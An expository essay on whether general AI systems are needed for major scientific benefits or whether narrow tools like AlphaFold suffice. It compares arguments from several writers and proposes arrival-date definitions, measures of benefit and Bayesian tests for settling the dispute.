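# Observations that could settle whether general AI is needed for major scientific benefits

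## The dispute over narrow and general AI in science

Scientists use both narrow and general artificial intelligence (AI). A narrow system is built and trained for a single family of scientific tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A general system, today usually a large language model with tools, works across many fields without being rebuilt for each one. People who agree that AI will matter for science disagree about which kind will produce the large benefits, such as cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease or cheap clean energy.

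Writers on the subject give three answers. The narrow-sufficiency view is that narrow systems and human scientists would deliver most major benefits about as soon as general systems would. The general-necessity view is that most of those benefits would come much later, or not at all, without general systems. The other-limits view is that data, experiments, trials and institutions determine the speed of progress, so neither kind of AI changes it much. The main statements of these views are essays and interviews, not research papers, and most of their authors also have a position on whether anyone should build general AI.

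### AlphaFold and the language-model agent

AlphaFold, built by the Google laboratory DeepMind, is the standard example of a narrow system. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the string as input and predicts the shape, accurately enough at the atomic scale for experimenters to use. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes its development. The text is a conversation between Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, and James Manyika, a Google executive. The system learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over thirty to forty years with electron microscopes and other costly equipment. It could then produce a plausible structure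 for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. DeepMind ran it on all 200 million known proteins and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put the results in a free database. The effect on biologists' output has to be measured separately.

The problem suited the method unusually well. Hassabis looks for three properties in a scientific question before applying today's techniques: a space of possible answers too large to search by brute force, enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn the layout of that space, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, and checking them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. The 150,000 known structures were, in his words, "just about enough data" to learn which regions were worth searching. AlphaFold 2, the version that solved the problem, predicts a static shape; AlphaFold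 3 extends the method to pairs of interacting molecules. Modelling a whole cell, with its cascades of interactions among many molecules, is still an ambition. People still choose the protein, decide why its shape matters and run the experiment that follows.

A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and has then been trained further to follow instructions and work through problems. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a search engine, a program for running code, scientific databases or laboratory equipment. A user states a goal in plain language. The model writes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next step, until it reports an answer or stops without one. The same agent can read papers on a disease and then debug a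 climate simulation. It can also call AlphaFold as a tool, so the two forms of AI can be used together in practice. Semafor has published a forecast in which such models run experiments in fully automated laboratories, analyse the results and design the next round.

### The case for narrow systems

In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre argues that humanity can have almost everything it wants from AI without artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Definitions of AGI vary. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, while Aguirre means one that is autonomous, general and highly capable at once. Aguirre wants to stop short of that combination, and he uses the name Tool AI for systems that stay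 under human control. He reasons that the physicists, biologists and chemists already working in physics and medicine will make enormous gains if they have powerful tools. Some of the most capable tools also need relatively little computation. He estimates that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

Besides narrow systems like AlphaFold, Tool AI includes general systems that only answer questions, general systems at human level but no higher, and assemblies of modules whose workings people can follow. Aguirre also sketches a model with half its computing budget devoted to general training and the other half to a few specialities. It is therefore slightly inaccurate to cite him as a defender of purely narrow systems.

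Karl von Wendt argues that specialised AI can bring major benefits without general AI. He wrote *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* after signing the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a six-month pause in AI development. The essay notes that past technologies, such as cars and helicopters, each served particular purposes, yet together they would look like magic to a visitor from the seventeenth century. He expects specialised AI to follow the same pattern and thinks it could cure most diseases. He also considers AlphaFold more valuable to humanity than large language models. He prefers narrow systems because he thinks they are safer. He argues that a program that predicts protein shapes doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it will not come to seek power or protect its own existence.

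Aguirre grants that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". Von Wendt grants that no collection of narrow systems would match one self-improving AGI, and that building many specialised systems may be harder and more expensive. So neither holds the strict narrow-sufficiency view, that narrow AI would deliver the benefits about as soon as AGI would. Both think that some of the benefits will arrive later without AGI and that the wait is worth it.

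Their case reduces to three premises. The word "factual" stands beside any premise that observation could in principle show to be false.

1. Specialised or tightly controlled AI, in the hands of human scientists, can produce nearly all the benefits people hope for. (Factual.)
2. What humanity loses by going without AGI is mostly time. (Factual, though neither author says how much time.)
3. The danger of an uncontrollable AGI outweighs that loss. (Partly factual, since it rests on an estimate of the danger; partly a judgement of value.)

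### The case for general systems

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, thinks that treating AI as an instrument misses most of what it could do. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a future system, which he calls powerful AI, that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and run as millions of copies. He complains that biologists judge AI as a method of data analysis, which can make better use of existing data but cannot produce more data or improve its quality. He thinks they should compare it to a "virtual biologist" who designs experiments, has robots or human staff run them, and invents new methods of measurement.

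In support, Amodei estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more intelligence would speed up such discoveries, for several reasons. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects often began as poorly funded afterthoughts. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI system could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold and fit the next 50 to 100 years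 of biological progress into 5 to 10. He does not predict a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time and some must follow others.

Amodei cites AlphaFold, a narrow tool in a narrow domain, as a proof of principle, but he does not consider what a hundred more tools like it would do. He measures the 50 to 100 years of progress against what human biologists would achieve unaided. If his biology argument is sound, it shows that general AI would bring large benefits, but not that general AI is the only way to get them.

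In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett defends faster AI development on the ground that it would help billions of people alive now. A reader, Guy Raveh, suggested in the comments that society could speed up beneficial tools like AlphaFold and slow down language models. Barnett replied that he expects AlphaFold to do far less for human health than general-purpose digital agents able to substitute for workers in many kinds of jobs. He argued that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put magnetic resonance scanners into hospitals, because the scanners needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. For similar reasons, he predicts that better medical AI alone will not cure cancer or reverse ageing. He adds that general agents are dangerous because they are useful, so removing the danger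 would mean losing some of the usefulness.

Hassabis's position is harder to classify. He runs a laboratory that aims to build AGI, and he hopes that by 2050 people will be living in a "golden era" of discovery that follows it. In the conversation with Manyika, he describes AI over the next decade or so as a tool that could make scientists ten or a hundred times more efficient, while people continue to supply the hypotheses. He does not claim that only AGI can deliver the benefits. But his remark about the limits of such tools lends some support to the general-necessity view. He thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that it requires a creativity he did not find in the AI of early 2026. As a test, he proposes training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

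The case for general systems comes down to premises that are all factual:

1. Ingenuity, more than money or laboratory time, limits how fast the discoveries that drive biology arrive. (Factual; Amodei.)
2. An AI that does the whole of a researcher's work can multiply that ingenuity, and one that only analyses data cannot. (Factual; Amodei.)
3. Turning discoveries into better health takes industries outside medicine, which medical AI alone will not build. (Factual; Barnett.)

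### The case that something else sets the pace

Emilia Javorsky's *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) rejects the assumption, which she says underlies AI companies' promises, that a lack of intelligence is the main barrier to new cancer treatments. Javorsky is a physician and directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found. In her account, science already has more brilliant people than it has laboratory benches for, and approvals of new drugs stayed flat even as medical knowledge grew faster. That knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, 73 days by 2020.

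Javorsky points to other obstacles. Biology has no complete set of rules from which a computer could derive answers, so people have to measure it, and the measurements are sparse and often unreliable. A trial also cannot finish before the disease has had time to progress. Financial incentives are another obstacle. Javorsky gives the example of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020. Patients still cannot get it because new antibiotics are not profitable.

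Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that no AI can simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living patient. Nobody has rules for the body equivalent to the equations that meteorologists use to describe the atmosphere.

Javorsky still favours some uses of AI in medicine. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she praised models that scientists build on carefully curated data to read mammograms, predict whether a new compound will be toxic, or judge during an operation whether the surgeon has removed all of a tumour. She would fund the same kind of work as Aguirre and von Wendt, but her expectations differ from theirs. She thinks these tools remove particular bottlenecks, while the largest ones will remain until trials, data collection and payment are reformed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, accepts much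 of her account of the system but thinks she underestimates the benefit of better algorithms. In his view, beating cancer will take both economic change and a deeper kind of AI that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology.

Her premises are these:

1. Missing data, the slowness of biology, regulation and incentives hold back cures more than any shortage of intelligence does. (Factual.)
2. A more intelligent system could not remove those obstacles by being more intelligent. (Factual.)
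3. The race to superintelligence draws money away from work that would remove them. (Factual; that the money should go back is a judgement of value.)

Amodei's list of limiting factors looks much like Javorsky's. It includes the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of living things and the constraints of law and habit. He disagrees with her on the second premise, because he expects intelligence to find ways around these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. Barnett's scanner example also concerns limits other than research, but he expects general agents to build the missing industries. The two sides also disagree about the record so far. Amodei says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, while Javorsky, summarizing her essay, describes cancer mortality as largely flat.

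### What turns on the answer

The dispute bears on whether doing without general AI would lead to deaths, and how many. Tristan Harris, who interviewed Javorsky for the Center for Humane Technology, described the argument he hears from people who want to go faster, which is that if superintelligent AI can cure cancer, whoever slows it down is letting people die. Barnett would accept a year's delay if it lowered the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one percentage point, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in those ten years.

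That refusal depends on which of the three views is right. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and nearly a billion lives is more than ten times that. Suppose, for illustration, that narrow systems and human scientists would save nine in ten of those people anyway. A decade without general AI would then lead to a little under 100 million deaths, which is close to the 80 million expected from the extinction risk. If trials and missing data would have held up the cures in any case, going without general AI would cause fewer deaths still, perhaps almost none.

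Aguirre says that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", which assumes that few people would die during the wait. Barnett estimates that nearly a billion would. Javorsky argues that pursuing AGI also leads to deaths, because patients who have cancer now cannot wait for a future machine and capital is finite. She compares the $540 billion she expects private markets to spend on building superintelligence in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of the National Cancer Institute, which funds most fundamental cancer research in the United States.

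## What "needed", "general" and "major benefit" have to mean

Suppose a drug for Alzheimer's disease reaches patients in 2040, and everyone agrees that it would have arrived in 2044 without general AI. Given the same facts, Amodei could say that the drug needed general AI because patients got it four years sooner, while von Wendt could say that it didn't because they would have got it anyway. They might also disagree about whether a drug that slows the disease without curing it is a major benefit.

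Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, warn that vague terms lead to claims nobody can refute. They want researchers to define specific, measurable properties before arguing about whether those properties are desirable. The same advice applies to "needed", "general" and "major".

### Three grades of necessity

Strict necessity is the claim that no major benefit will come without general AI. It can only concern future benefits, since penicillin and the smallpox vaccine are older than computers. A single major benefit from a narrow system would refute it, and no author in this dispute defends it. The opposite extreme is that narrow systems can deliver every major benefit, and one major benefit beyond their reach would refute that too.

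Majority necessity is the claim that most major benefits will not come without general AI. To refute it, someone would have to list the major benefits and find that at least half arrived without general systems. The result depends on how the list divides the benefits, since cancer could be one entry or a hundred. The claim also has no deadline. If a benefit has not arrived by 2060, narrow systems might still deliver it in 2061.

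Counting discoveries that involved general AI will also be misleading once nearly every laboratory uses a language model for something, because nearly every discovery will then have involved general AI, whether or not the AI made any difference. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička 2026), a survey of AI in research, cites an estimate that AI-assisted writing made up as much as 22% of published computer science work by September 2024.

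Delay necessity is the claim that the benefits would come much later without general AI. Evidence that narrow systems would have been only slightly slower would refute it. That evidence is hard to get, because it requires estimating how long the benefits would have taken without general AI. But delay is what Aguirre, Amodei and Barnett argue about. A claim about delay can also express the other two grades, since a benefit that never comes has an infinite delay, and "most benefits" becomes a count of the benefits with long delays.

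### A working definition based on arrival dates

What follows is a working definition, and none of the authors discussed here proposed it. Take one benefit, such as a treatment that halves deaths from pancreatic cancer, and choose a starting date. Then estimate how many years it would take to arrive in three situations:

- T0 is the arrival date if all AI stays frozen at its level on the starting date.
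- TN is the arrival date if narrow systems keep improving and general systems stay frozen.
- TG is the arrival date if general systems improve too.

"Frozen" does not mean "withdrawn". Scientists keep AlphaFold and today's language models in all three situations, so the definition concerns further development only. Finally, choose a threshold D, the longest delay that still counts as small. The benefit then falls under one of the three views:

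1. If T0 − TG is at most D, the other-limits view holds.
2. If T0 − TG is more than D and TN − TG is at most D, the narrow-sufficiency view holds.
3. If both differences are more than D, the general-necessity view holds.

The check on T0 − TG has to come first. If neither kind of AI can speed up a benefit, TN and TG will be nearly equal, and without that check the benefit would count as a success for narrow systems.

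The table applies the rule to four invented cases, with D set at 5 years.

| Case | T0 | TN | TG | T0 − TG | TN − TG | View that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools save most of the time | 30 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 2 | Narrow sufficiency |
| General systems save most of the time | 30 | 28 | 10 | 20 | 18 | General necessity |
| Trials take up most of the time | 14 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 1 | Other limits |
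| Both kinds save a little | 26 | 24 | 20 | 6 | 4 | Narrow sufficiency |

In the top row, AI brings the benefit forward by 20 years, and narrow systems alone bring it forward by 18. Going without further general AI would delay the benefit by two years, so we can fairly call narrow systems sufficient. In the case with long trials, suppose that testing and approval take ten of the fourteen years and that no AI can shorten them. Those ten years are part of all three dates, so they cancel out in the subtraction. Only four years remain for any AI to save, which is less than D.

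In the bottom row, AI saves six years in total, which is more than D, so the other-limits view fails. General systems account for four of those years. Because four is less than D, the case counts as narrow sufficiency, even though narrow AI saves only two years. That label is literally correct if a delay of up to five years still counts as "about as soon", but citing the case as a success for narrow tools would be misleading.

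The label in this case also depends heavily on D. With a D of 3 years, the same dates would support general necessity, and with a D of 6 they would support the other-limits view. Forecasters should fix D in advance, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the dates could choose it to get the label they want. They should also report the differences along with the label. Here, narrow systems saved two years (T0 − TN), and general systems saved four more (TN − TG). Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths from a decade's delay comes to almost 100 million a year. If the four-year delay applied to medicine as a whole, it would mean nearly 400 million deaths by his estimate, even though the label would be "narrow sufficiency".

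The rule also assumes that additional AI never slows a benefit down. Javorsky's point about diverted money implies that it might. Suppose T0 is 26, TN is 12 and TG is 24. T0 − TG is only 2, so the rule would give "other limits", although narrow progress alone would have brought the benefit 14 years sooner. When TG is later than TN, it is better to report the three dates without a label.

The definition helps show what each author has left out. If today's AI adds little to what biologists would do unaided, Amodei's forecast that 50 to 100 years of biology could fit into 5 to 10 years implies a gap of at least 40 years between T0 and TG. That gap would rule out the other-limits view for any plausible D, but Amodei gives no TN. Aguirre and von Wendt accept that TN is later than TG but don't estimate by how much. Javorsky's argument implies that T0 and TG are close together for cancer cures,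 at least until trials and data collection improve. We won't be able to observe TN directly either, because companies are developing both kinds of AI, so we will observe TG at most.

Forecasters can judge the views as a whole by applying the rule to each benefit on an agreed list and counting the labels. The general-necessity view would be right if it held for more than half of the benefits. It's possible that no view would reach half.

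### Which systems count as general

Estimating TN requires deciding which systems stay frozen. A common starting point is *Levels of AGI*, a framework that Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It separates narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. Its table of examples places AlphaFold under "Superhuman Narrow AI". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table and adds a middle column, "Broad", for systems that handle diverse tasks in multiple domains without being fully general.

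*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also objects to a simple two-way division, and grades generality from G.0 to G.5. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo is at G.1 because it has mastered one task. A Waymo self-driving car is at G.2 because it handles a set of closely related tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that could use tools, is at G.3 because it succeeds in several different domains. A system at G.5 could do everything that human cognition can. These grades are more informative than a two-way division, but a forecaster who wants to freeze general AI still has to choose the grade at which AI counts as general.

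Separating general from specialized AI requires choosing a meaning of "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight in the machine-learning literature, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts, and the ability to take a problem stated in general language. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, stress the difference between AI that can do a task immediately and AI that can learn to do it. If being able to learn a task through retraining were enough, almost any modern design would be general. Awad (2025), in *Types of AI and their use in science*, explains that the transformer, the network design behind large language models, can process sentences or strings of DNA. AlphaFold 3 also uses it, so a network's design is a poor guide to whether the finished system is general.

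Regulators have had to write down an actual rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) presume that a model is general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. That is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion adjustable parameters on a large dataset.
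- It can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

The European Commission chose computation because developers can estimate it easily. It admits that the measure is an imperfect proxy for generality and therefore allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it does only a narrow set of tasks. Neither is a weather model of the same size. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is "not an absolute rule", so someone still has to look at what the model can do in difficult cases.

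A working rule for the question about science can begin with what the model can do. A system is general if it meets both of these conditions:

- It contains a trained model that can do several kinds of work in unrelated fields, without retraining, as well as a typical skilled adult.
- It could not do its job without that model.

The "typical skilled adult" comes from *Levels of AGI*, which calls a system "Competent" when it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults. "Several" needs a number, for example three kinds of work in each of three fields. The standard also needs tests, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind framework, reports that this area still lacks empirical grounding.

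AlphaFold 3 is easy to classify as narrow. According to Jedlička, it models interactions involving DNA, RNA and small drug molecules as well as proteins, but all of this work concerns the structures of molecules. It cannot write a climate simulation or summarise a paper.

A genome language model is harder to classify. Developers train it on DNA in much the same way as they train other models on text, which is why its name includes "language". Biologists might use one model both to judge whether a mutation is harmful and to draft a new sequence. It is narrow under the working rule because it does these different kinds of work only in genetics and neighbouring fields. It would no longer be narrow if bacterial and human genetics were listed as unrelated fields, so forecasters need to settle the list as well. The General Physics Transformer is a similar borderline case in physics. Jedlička reports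 that it can model fluid flow, shock waves and heat convection, including under conditions that were not in its training data. Its developers call it a possible "universal physics engine". It is still narrow under the working rule because it does one kind of work, simulation, in one science.

AlphaEvolve uses a general model for a specialised job. Jedlička describes it as an evolutionary coding agent built on Google's language model Gemini. Systems of this type propose changes to a program, score the results automatically and build on the best versions. AlphaEvolve found improved algorithms, including one for multiplying matrices. It counts as general, even though it only works on problems where a computer can score the answer, because Gemini can do many kinds of work and AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini to write the proposals. That classification is provisional, because if a small model trained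 only on code could replace Gemini without making the results worse, AlphaEvolve would no longer meet the second condition and would count as narrow.

When a language model operates specialised tools, classifying the system as general does not show how much the model and the tools each contributed. ChemAgents, another of Jedlička's examples, uses Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to control a robotic chemistry laboratory. It reads the literature, designs experiments, runs the equipment and analyses the results. It used data from 100 automated experiments to optimise a catalyst containing five metals. ChemAgents is general under the rule because the language model plans and coordinates the work. However, a chemist could have operated the same robots, and the language model could not have made the catalyst without them. Researchers can measure each part's contribution by testing the system without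 the model or without the tools.

These cases are less troublesome than they look because the definition of TN freezes general AI but doesn't remove it, so AlphaEvolve with its present version of Gemini and ChemAgents both remain available. Whether their successors count as narrow or general progress depends on why they are better. A future ChemAgents that discovers more because it has faster robots and better chemistry simulators is narrow progress, but if it needs a more capable language model, the progress is general.

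Aguirre's proposal falls between the two. Tool AI, as *Keep the Future Human* defines it, includes general-purpose systems as long as people keep control of them, so evidence that Tool AI is enough would not show that narrow AI is enough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel show that autonomy and generality can vary separately, since the Waymo car is more autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less general. Testing Aguirre's plan would require a fourth date, for a world in which general tools keep improving under human control and nobody builds autonomous AGI.

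### When a general system builds the narrow one

A general system can also contribute indirectly, by writing the code for a narrow system, preparing its data and training it. Suppose a future language model builds a program that predicts which compounds are toxic, and chemists then use the program to find a safe drug without consulting the language model. A record of the tools used in the discovery would list only the narrow program.

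We can settle this case by comparing arrival dates, without deciding who authored the program. In the TN world, the future language model does not exist, so programmers have to build the toxicity program with the help of today's models. If they would finish it one year later and nothing else would change, TN − TG is one year and the future model's indirect contribution was small. If they would need fifteen years to think of the method, general AI was necessary, even though a narrow program found the drug. Defenders of narrow sufficiency can therefore count a successful specialist program as evidence only if they show that people would have built it nearly as soon without general AI.

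Automation of this kind does not always require a general system. Awad describes automated machine learning (AutoML), which prepares data, chooses a type of model and adjusts its settings with little human input. It works in many fields but does only one kind of work, so it is narrow under the rule. Further progress in AutoML would belong in TN.

Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialists for important scientific work. They argue that a system with limited resources does better at one task if it does not also have to cover unrelated ones, and that engineers can combine specialists where necessary. Such a combination could count as narrow if none of its models worked across fields. But they also hope for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. A system that could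 produce a new specialist whenever scientists needed one might well be general, even though each specialist would be narrow. Their case for specialisation therefore does not show that narrow progress alone would be enough.

Ideas also pass from general AI to narrow AI. Language models and AlphaFold 3 both use transformers, and a halt to general AI might slow the discovery of the next useful network design. A forecaster estimating TN has to say whether research on such designs continues. The simplest assumption is that it does, and that developers stop only the training of more capable general systems.

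### How large a benefit has to be

Goldfeder and colleagues restrict their definition of intelligence to tasks that have "utility". They do not define utility, but they mention economic value and societal agreement as possible measures. Economic value is a poor measure for medicine. Halicin, the antibiotic in Javorsky's example, is unprofitable but could help many patients. Three other measures are more promising.

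**Healthy life-years.** A healthy life-year is a year lived in good health, and a year with illness or disability counts as a fraction of one. A forecaster might call a benefit major if it adds, say, ten million healthy life-years within a decade of its introduction. Forecasters can use this measure to compare a vaccine with a cancer drug, and it counts only what reaches patients, so halicin would score zero. But the total takes years to measure and depends on prices and health services as well as science. The measure also favours common diseases. Jedlička mentions a drug candidate from the company Recursion, now in early and mid-stage trials, for familial adenomatous polyposis, a rare inherited disorder that causes precancerous growths in the gut. The only established treatment is removal of the colon. A drug that worked could transform patients' lives and still fall far short of ten million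 healthy life-years.

**Approved therapies.** Regulators' approvals are the easiest measure to use because anyone can check their dates. But all approvals count equally, so a cure for a common cancer would count the same as a slightly different version of an existing pill. Forecasters could reduce this problem by counting only treatments for conditions that had none, but they would still miss prevention, surgery and research tools. For example, researchers used AlphaFold 2 and laboratory work to determine the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein the malaria parasite needs to develop inside mosquitoes, after leading experimental methods had failed. The structure can help scientists design a vaccine, but it would add nothing to the count unless a vaccine won approval.

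**Expert ranking.** Specialists could list the most important advances of each decade. Of the three measures, only this one works for pure knowledge. The list would probably include AlphaFold, given the Nobel Prize. It might also include a 2026 result in which a general-purpose OpenAI model resolved a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős; Jedlička reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called it a milestone. But experts follow fashions, and their opinions about AI may affect their choices unless a resolution panel hides which system did the work. The panel also needs a fixed standard, such as past discoveries that a new one has to match, because there will be a top ten even in a decade when nothing important happens.

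The choice among these measures can change the answer. If expert ranking decides what is major, AlphaFold is already a strong counterexample to the claim that narrow AI can't produce major benefits. If only approved therapies count, AlphaFold isn't a counterexample until someone traces an approved drug back to it. Mathematical results could support the view that general AI is needed under an expert ranking, but they would add nothing to a count of healthy life-years until someone found a medical use for them.

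Separate lists for health, energy and knowledge are therefore better than one combined score. Healthy life-years are a suitable measure for the health list, with approvals as an early sign of progress. The energy list could use a threshold based on the cost of clean electricity, as long as that includes the cost of keeping the supply reliable. The knowledge list needs the expert panel. Each list should also have its own D, because five years may be a short delay for a drug, which needs clinical trials, but a long one for a proof.

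## When an observation favours one answer over another

An observation favours one view over another only if it was more probable under that view. Von Wendt and Amodei both cite AlphaFold in support of their views, and a success that fits both does little to settle which is right.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable it was. To find it, divide the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true by its probability if a rival is true. Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out in several forms, connects this ratio to belief. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

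new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of one view against another are the first view's probability divided by the second's. Someone who gives each of two views a 50% probability starts at odds of 1 to 1. If an observation is four times as probable under the first view as under the second, the odds become 4 to 1, and the first view's probability rises to 80%.

### Two invented observations

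The next two examples apply the rule to all three views, starting each with a probability of one third. Nobody has measured the likelihoods, so the values here are illustrative, and readers who disagree can use their own.

In the first example, a drug designed by a narrow system receives regulatory approval within ten years. The probability of this is 0.8 under narrow sufficiency. It is still 0.6 under general necessity, because general AI could be needed for most major benefits even if specialised tools produce some individual drugs. Under the other-limits view it is 0.5, because some drugs still get through slow trials.

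In the second example, researchers give two groups of human teams the same specialised tools, and give one group general agents as well. The teams with agents produce twice as many confirmed results. The probability of this result is 0.1 if narrow tools and human scientists are already enough, and 0.05 if experiments and data limit the pace of progress. If general AI is necessary, the probability is only 0.5, because today's models might be too weak to have this effect.

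| | Narrow sufficiency | General necessity | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of the approved drug | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability after the approval | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of the doubled yield | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability after the doubling | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. The likelihoods for the drug are in the ratio 8 to 6 to 5, which adds up to 19, so the highest updated probability is 8/19, or 0.42. For the doubling, the ratio is 2 to 10 to 1, and the highest is 10/13, or 0.77.

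The approval would be famous, but it would raise the probability of narrow sufficiency by only about nine percentage points. The doubling would raise the probability of general necessity by 44 points, though it might interest only specialists. Narrow sufficiency would need six independent approvals to lead general necessity by as much as it would trail after a single doubling.

If the ten years passed without an approval, the likelihoods would be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and the probability of narrow sufficiency would fall to 0.18. The lack of an approval would therefore be more informative than an approval. Anyone choosing which observation to wait for has to consider both outcomes and their probabilities, which is the idea behind the value of information.

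### Blaming something else when a prediction fails

The 0.5 for general necessity in the second example depends both on that view and on an assumption about how strong today's models are. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that every experiment in physics relies on such assumptions, so none can test a hypothesis alone.

One of Duhem's examples is Isaac Newton's theory that light consists of tiny, fast projectiles. Together with other assumptions about how transparent materials attract and repel the projectiles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault compared the speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem concluded that the theory or at least one of the other assumptions was false, but that the experiment could not show which. With enough effort, physicists could probably have kept the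 projectiles and changed another assumption. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and inspect it.

Defenders of narrow AI and defenders of general AI can both blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption, which is one that the prediction depended on but that isn't part of their view.

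| Assumption to blame | After specialised systems fail | After general systems fail |
|---|---|---|
| There was enough data | The field had nothing like AlphaFold's 150,000 known structures | The agents had only published data and no laboratory to produce more |
| There was enough investment | The money went to language models | Nobody paid to connect the agents to robots and instruments |
| The models were strong enough | Specialists had not yet found the right design for the problem | The next generation will manage it |

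Defenders of the other-limits view have to explain each AI success as an exception. If a cure arrives early, they can say that the disease happened to have good data or an unusually quick trial.

Any of these excuses may be true. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) suggested that AI-designed drugs might be arriving slowly for reasons that have little to do with the technology's limits. It reported that more than $18 billion had gone into over 200 companies, which makes too little investment seem a weak excuse, but also that venture funding for such companies had fallen to about half its 2021 peak, which makes that excuse more plausible.

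Duhem's argument still allows evidence to count against a view. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, points out that Duhem denied only that an experiment could conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis. He did not claim that changing other assumptions could always save it. An explanation offered to excuse a failed prediction can itself be tested. If missing data explains why a specialised model failed on Alzheimer's disease, similar models should do well on diseases with plentiful data.

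### Tests that a false view would probably fail

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) recalled how easily followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain anything. If one man pushed a child into the water to drown it and another gave his life trying to save the child, they could say that feelings of inferiority had driven the first to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second to prove he dared to attempt the rescue. They saw confirmation everywhere, which Popper came to regard as the theory's weakness. But Einstein had predicted that starlight would bend by a definite amount as it passed the sun. If astronomers had found no such effect during the eclipse of 1919, that would have refuted him.

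Popper therefore demanded that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He knew that people can always rescue a theory afterwards by adding an assumption, but he thought each rescue lowers the theory's scientific standing.

His demand is also a practical answer to Duhem. A defender of narrow systems can write down in advance how much data, money and time a specialised model needs for a given problem. If the model gets all of these and still fails, the defender can no longer blame a shortage of them. A defender of general systems can likewise name the generation of models that ought to succeed.

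In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) says a claim that agrees with the data has passed a severe test only if it would very probably have agreed less well had it been false. By this standard, the approved drug is a poor test of narrow sufficiency, because approval would still have at least an even chance if that view were false. The doubled yield is a much better test of general necessity, because it would have at most one chance in ten if either of the other views were true.

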